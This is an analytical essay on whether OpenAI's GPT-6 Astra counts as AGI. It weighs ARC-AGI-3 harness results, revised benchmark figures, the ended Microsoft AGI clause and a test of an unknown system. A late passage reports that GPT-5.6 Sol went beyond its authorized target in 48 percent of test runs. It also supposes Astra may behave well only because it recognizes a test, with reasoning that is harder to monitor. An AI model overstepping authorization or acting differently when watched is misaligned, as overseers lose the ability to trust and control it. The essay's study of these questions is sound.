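OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also quotes him saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and thought "it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

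He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He came closest to a definition when he said the real question was whether a system operates as you would expect of a real AI, one that can learn from you and adapt to your needs. He considered whether its memory is in the weights or in a file of notes to be one of the "details". This resembles a definition by performance, but it doesn't specify how much a system must learn or how well.

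Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, put it more bluntly on Sunday 6 September, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reprints the full post, which also mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that trained Astra and another 400,000 to come. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest in selling chips makes his word weak evidence for the claim, though the claim could still be true.

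The post contains no definition, and Huang's earlier remarks don't give a consistent one. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman had asked whether an AI could start and grow a technology business worth $1 billion. Fox Business adds that Huang and Nvidia have also defined AGI as passing professional exams with top-tier scores. By Fridman's measure, if AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September.

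The Next Web reports that Brockman used a definition from OpenAI's charter, "systems generally smarter than humans", but the charter's definition refers to economically valuable work. As the AGI Society noted, neither man named a definition or a test, so the examiner would have asked both of them to write down what they meant.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in the test series that Chollet began. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games require only basic knowledge that people share, and people can solve all of them.

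ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. If five people complete a level in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions, the baseline is 40. A system that needs 35 actions beats that baseline, even though two of the five people needed fewer.

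ARC Prize ran Astra on unpublished games using two harnesses (the software around a model). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

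| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games, and acknowledges that Astra did not. The baseline represents an ordinary successful player, not the best one. ARC Prize paid participants for their time and for each game they completed, which gave them more reason to finish than to save actions.

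This is impressive evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules by experiment. But when ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning about Astra. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, whereas a new hospital employee has to deal with colleagues who change their minds and problems nobody has defined. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

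OpenAI changed some of Astra's figures around the launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that an early draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, which became 99.9 percent on launch day. This change may have an innocent explanation, because ARC Prize's table lists the first score at maximum effort and the second at high effort, and OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort. OpenAI also revised several other figures after publication, including Astra's reported rate of hallucination (making things up), which it changed from 4.2 to 2.0 percent and then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting numbers to rerunning tests under slightly different conditions in search of the best score.

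### The model or the harness

Constantin (2026) argues in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the harness mattered more than the reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

The title is an overstatement, because the adapter doesn't produce such scores with every model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect the same two features had in July on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Sol scored 7.8 percent in the Standard harness. If the features tripled that score, they would have raised it to about 23 percent, far below 99.9 percent. Astra also did much better than Sol in the Standard harness, where neither model had those features.

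OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed to better match real-world performance. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

Someone learning a board game who forgot everything after each turn, and had only their own notes to go by, would do worse than usual, and their score would partly measure how well they took notes. Astra took good notes, such as one short line that recorded the turn, its position on the board, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. The human players could remember their earlier reasoning, so the Provider Adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, and it is also closer to what a customer would use.

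ARC Prize has a reasonable case for the Standard harness too. It gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. Being able to play only with one particular harness would seem a limitation. In a third harness, Astra could also write and run programs, and it built separate solvers for mazes, combat and moving patrols. The human players had no computer to program, so that result is much harder to compare with theirs.

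The 99.9 percent result is evidence that Astra is an AGI when its reasoning is preserved, but the 62.7 percent result counts against the claim that its weights are an AGI whatever software surrounds them. Brockman's view that the form of memory is a detail fits the first claim better, though he spoke only of "this model".

### The rest of the evidence

OpenAI's announcement listed results in mathematics, software, science and office work. Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. On AutomationBench, a set of multi-step business tasks, it scored 41.4 percent. This was more than double Sol's 18.1 percent, but an office worker who completed two-fifths of their tasks would probably still need a lot of supervision.

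Under the charter's definition, paid work is the most relevant thing to test. OpenAI's test of such work, GDPval, covers 44 occupations, but the newsletter Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials included no GDPval result. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position on it. On the firm's general index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7, according to OpenAI's own table. Anyone who calls Astra the first AGI because of its broad ability has to explain why the other two don't qualify. They might point to Astra's skill with computers and unfamiliar games, but the claim would then depend heavily on those two kinds of task.

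On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It noted that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. Its table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain from its design. Results from earlier models are a poor substitute for testing Astra, because Astra did worse than Sol on some tests. The society also lists the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. As Scientific American explains, this test requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee, which a model without a body can't attempt.

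Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI, complained that Huang's announcement came without evidence or definitions, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus referred to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, agreeing that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. One task is to learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, an ability for which ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence. Another is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

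Marcus and Brundage fixed the tasks and the threshold in advance, which Brockman and Huang did not do. But three of the ten tasks call for books, screenplays and scientific discoveries that could win the top prizes in their fields. To pass the required eight, a system must succeed at at least one of these three, which hardly any person could do. If Astra passed fewer than eight, that would therefore not show that it lacked human-level general intelligence.

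Forrester, a consultancy, used its own criteria and rated Astra more generously, as barely competent AGI, partly because Astra had built tools that nobody specified. It also noted that Astra lost what it had learned in the games when each run ended.

Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI attributed the proof to a more capable internal model, and Astra's part was to formalize and verify it. On that account, what looked like the best evidence of all is evidence that Astra can formalize and check a proof, but not that it can find one.

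### Who was supposed to judge

Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft to let an expert panel judge such a claim. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint statement of October 2025 made several things depend on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offer access to its models through Microsoft's Azure service, lasted until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
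- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement lasted until the panel verified AGI.

OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, so Microsoft had good reason to want a panel. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recalls a press report that an earlier contract defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. A narrow system that made enough money could have met that definition, so the panel would not necessarily have been looking for general intelligence. In February 2026 the companies said that their contractual definition, whatever it then was, and the process for applying it had not changed.

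OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement in April. Microsoft's licence for models and products became non-exclusive and runs through 2032. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read the new terms as removing the AGI clause.

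The April announcement removes the panel's role in the payments and ends the exclusivity, but it doesn't abolish the panel or settle what happens to the rights over research methods. Brockman went further at the Astra briefing, where Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". So he could welcome the AGI era without making a formal declaration for a panel to check.

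### The same results from a stranger

Suppose the stranger's system had produced all these results. The examiner doesn't know that OpenAI built it or that it was trained on 100,000 chips.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are much less convincing because people can solve all the games, so hidden players could too. A practised team might also use fewer actions than the median newcomer. ARC Prize's participants attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or one every ten minutes. If the examiner opened 50 different games at once and allowed twenty minutes, each hidden player could attempt two, so the stranger would need only about 25 players. To exclude them, the examiner would have to set a much tighter deadline, which a genuine machine might also miss.

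With a stranger's machine, the difference between the two harnesses would mean very little. ARC Prize can treat 62.7 percent as Astra's score without preserved reasoning because it knows which features of OpenAI's service it used. The stranger's machine could secretly save its reasoning after every request, recognize its own notes when they came back, and continue where it had left off. The examiner would be measuring the whole system and couldn't tell how well the model played without a memory.

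She should also trust the FrontierMath score less. Readers of Astra's score can take into account OpenAI's link to the problem set, but she couldn't do so for any link the stranger had.

New proofs are more robust evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. The proof is equally valid whoever found it, and nobody could have copied it from a published source. But the stranger chose the problem, so a group of mathematicians might have spent two years on it before he arrived. The open Erdős conjectures that Astra resolved are better evidence, because outsiders chose them and set the time limit. Even then, the examiner would have to run the test herself and consider whether hidden experts could have done the work in time.

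The Navier–Stokes proof might mislead her. We know only from OpenAI that Astra didn't produce it. If the proof had come through the stranger's window, she would probably have concluded that the system that played the games had also produced the proof.

Much of the remaining evidence would be worthless until she repeated it:

- Scores that the maker reports about its own system are only claims when they come from an anonymous stranger. OpenAI has a reputation to lose, and customers can run many of the tests again.
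- Results from earlier GPT models say nothing about a system with no known predecessors.
- Brockman has presumably seen Astra's internal test results, so his opinion carries a little weight in spite of his interest. The stranger's opinion of his own system carries almost none.

A claim of benevolence would be no easier to verify from behaviour. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, and reports that in one test Astra never went beyond its authorized target, while Sol did so in 48 percent of runs. If an outsider reproduced that result, it would show that Astra doesn't often overstep in this kind of test. Astra might still be behaving well because it recognizes the test, and its written reasoning, which might reveal this, is harder to monitor than Sol's.

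Failures are more likely to remain useful evidence. A low score on business tasks is evidence against general intelligence in either system, though somewhat weaker evidence for the stranger's system, because the examiner may have set it up badly.

### The verdict under each definition

The table gives a verdict on Astra from the published evidence of September 2026, and on an unnamed system with the same record.

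| Definition | GPT-6 Astra | The same record from an unnamed system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not verified: no demonstration that it outperforms people at most paid work | Not verified, and human help is still possible |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Plausible but not verified: there is no agreed list of tasks, and few results include a comparison with skilled adults | Unsupported until she repeats the tests under her own conditions |
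| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not verified, and doubtful if notes don't count as memory | The same |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No exact verdict: the games are a small sample of environments | The same, with less reason to trust the sample |
| Learning whatever any agent can learn (Yampolskiy) | Not verifiable from a finite record | The same |
| Artificial scientist (Bennett) | Partial support from mathematics and the games, but not across the sciences | Weaker, because people might have done the work |
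| Efficient acquisition of skills (Chollet) | Strong evidence within the games, but its prior training is unknown to outsiders | Not verifiable |
| The general algorithm (Ruthenis) | Not verified: OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture, and nobody has identified the algorithm | Not verifiable |

Brockman's claim is most defensible at the Competent level. Astra's results cover many kinds of intellectual work, and a system can fail a large minority of tasks and still meet that definition. To verify the claim, testers would have to give Astra and skilled adults the same random sample from a list of tasks agreed with OpenAI. ARC Prize did something like this for one family of games, but its human players were members of the public rather than experts. Testers could do the same for bookkeeping, translation or contract law without access to Astra's weights.

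ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that standard, Astra's low number of actions is the most important result in the record, since it measures learning and not just success. But the number excludes any practice Astra had with similar games in training.
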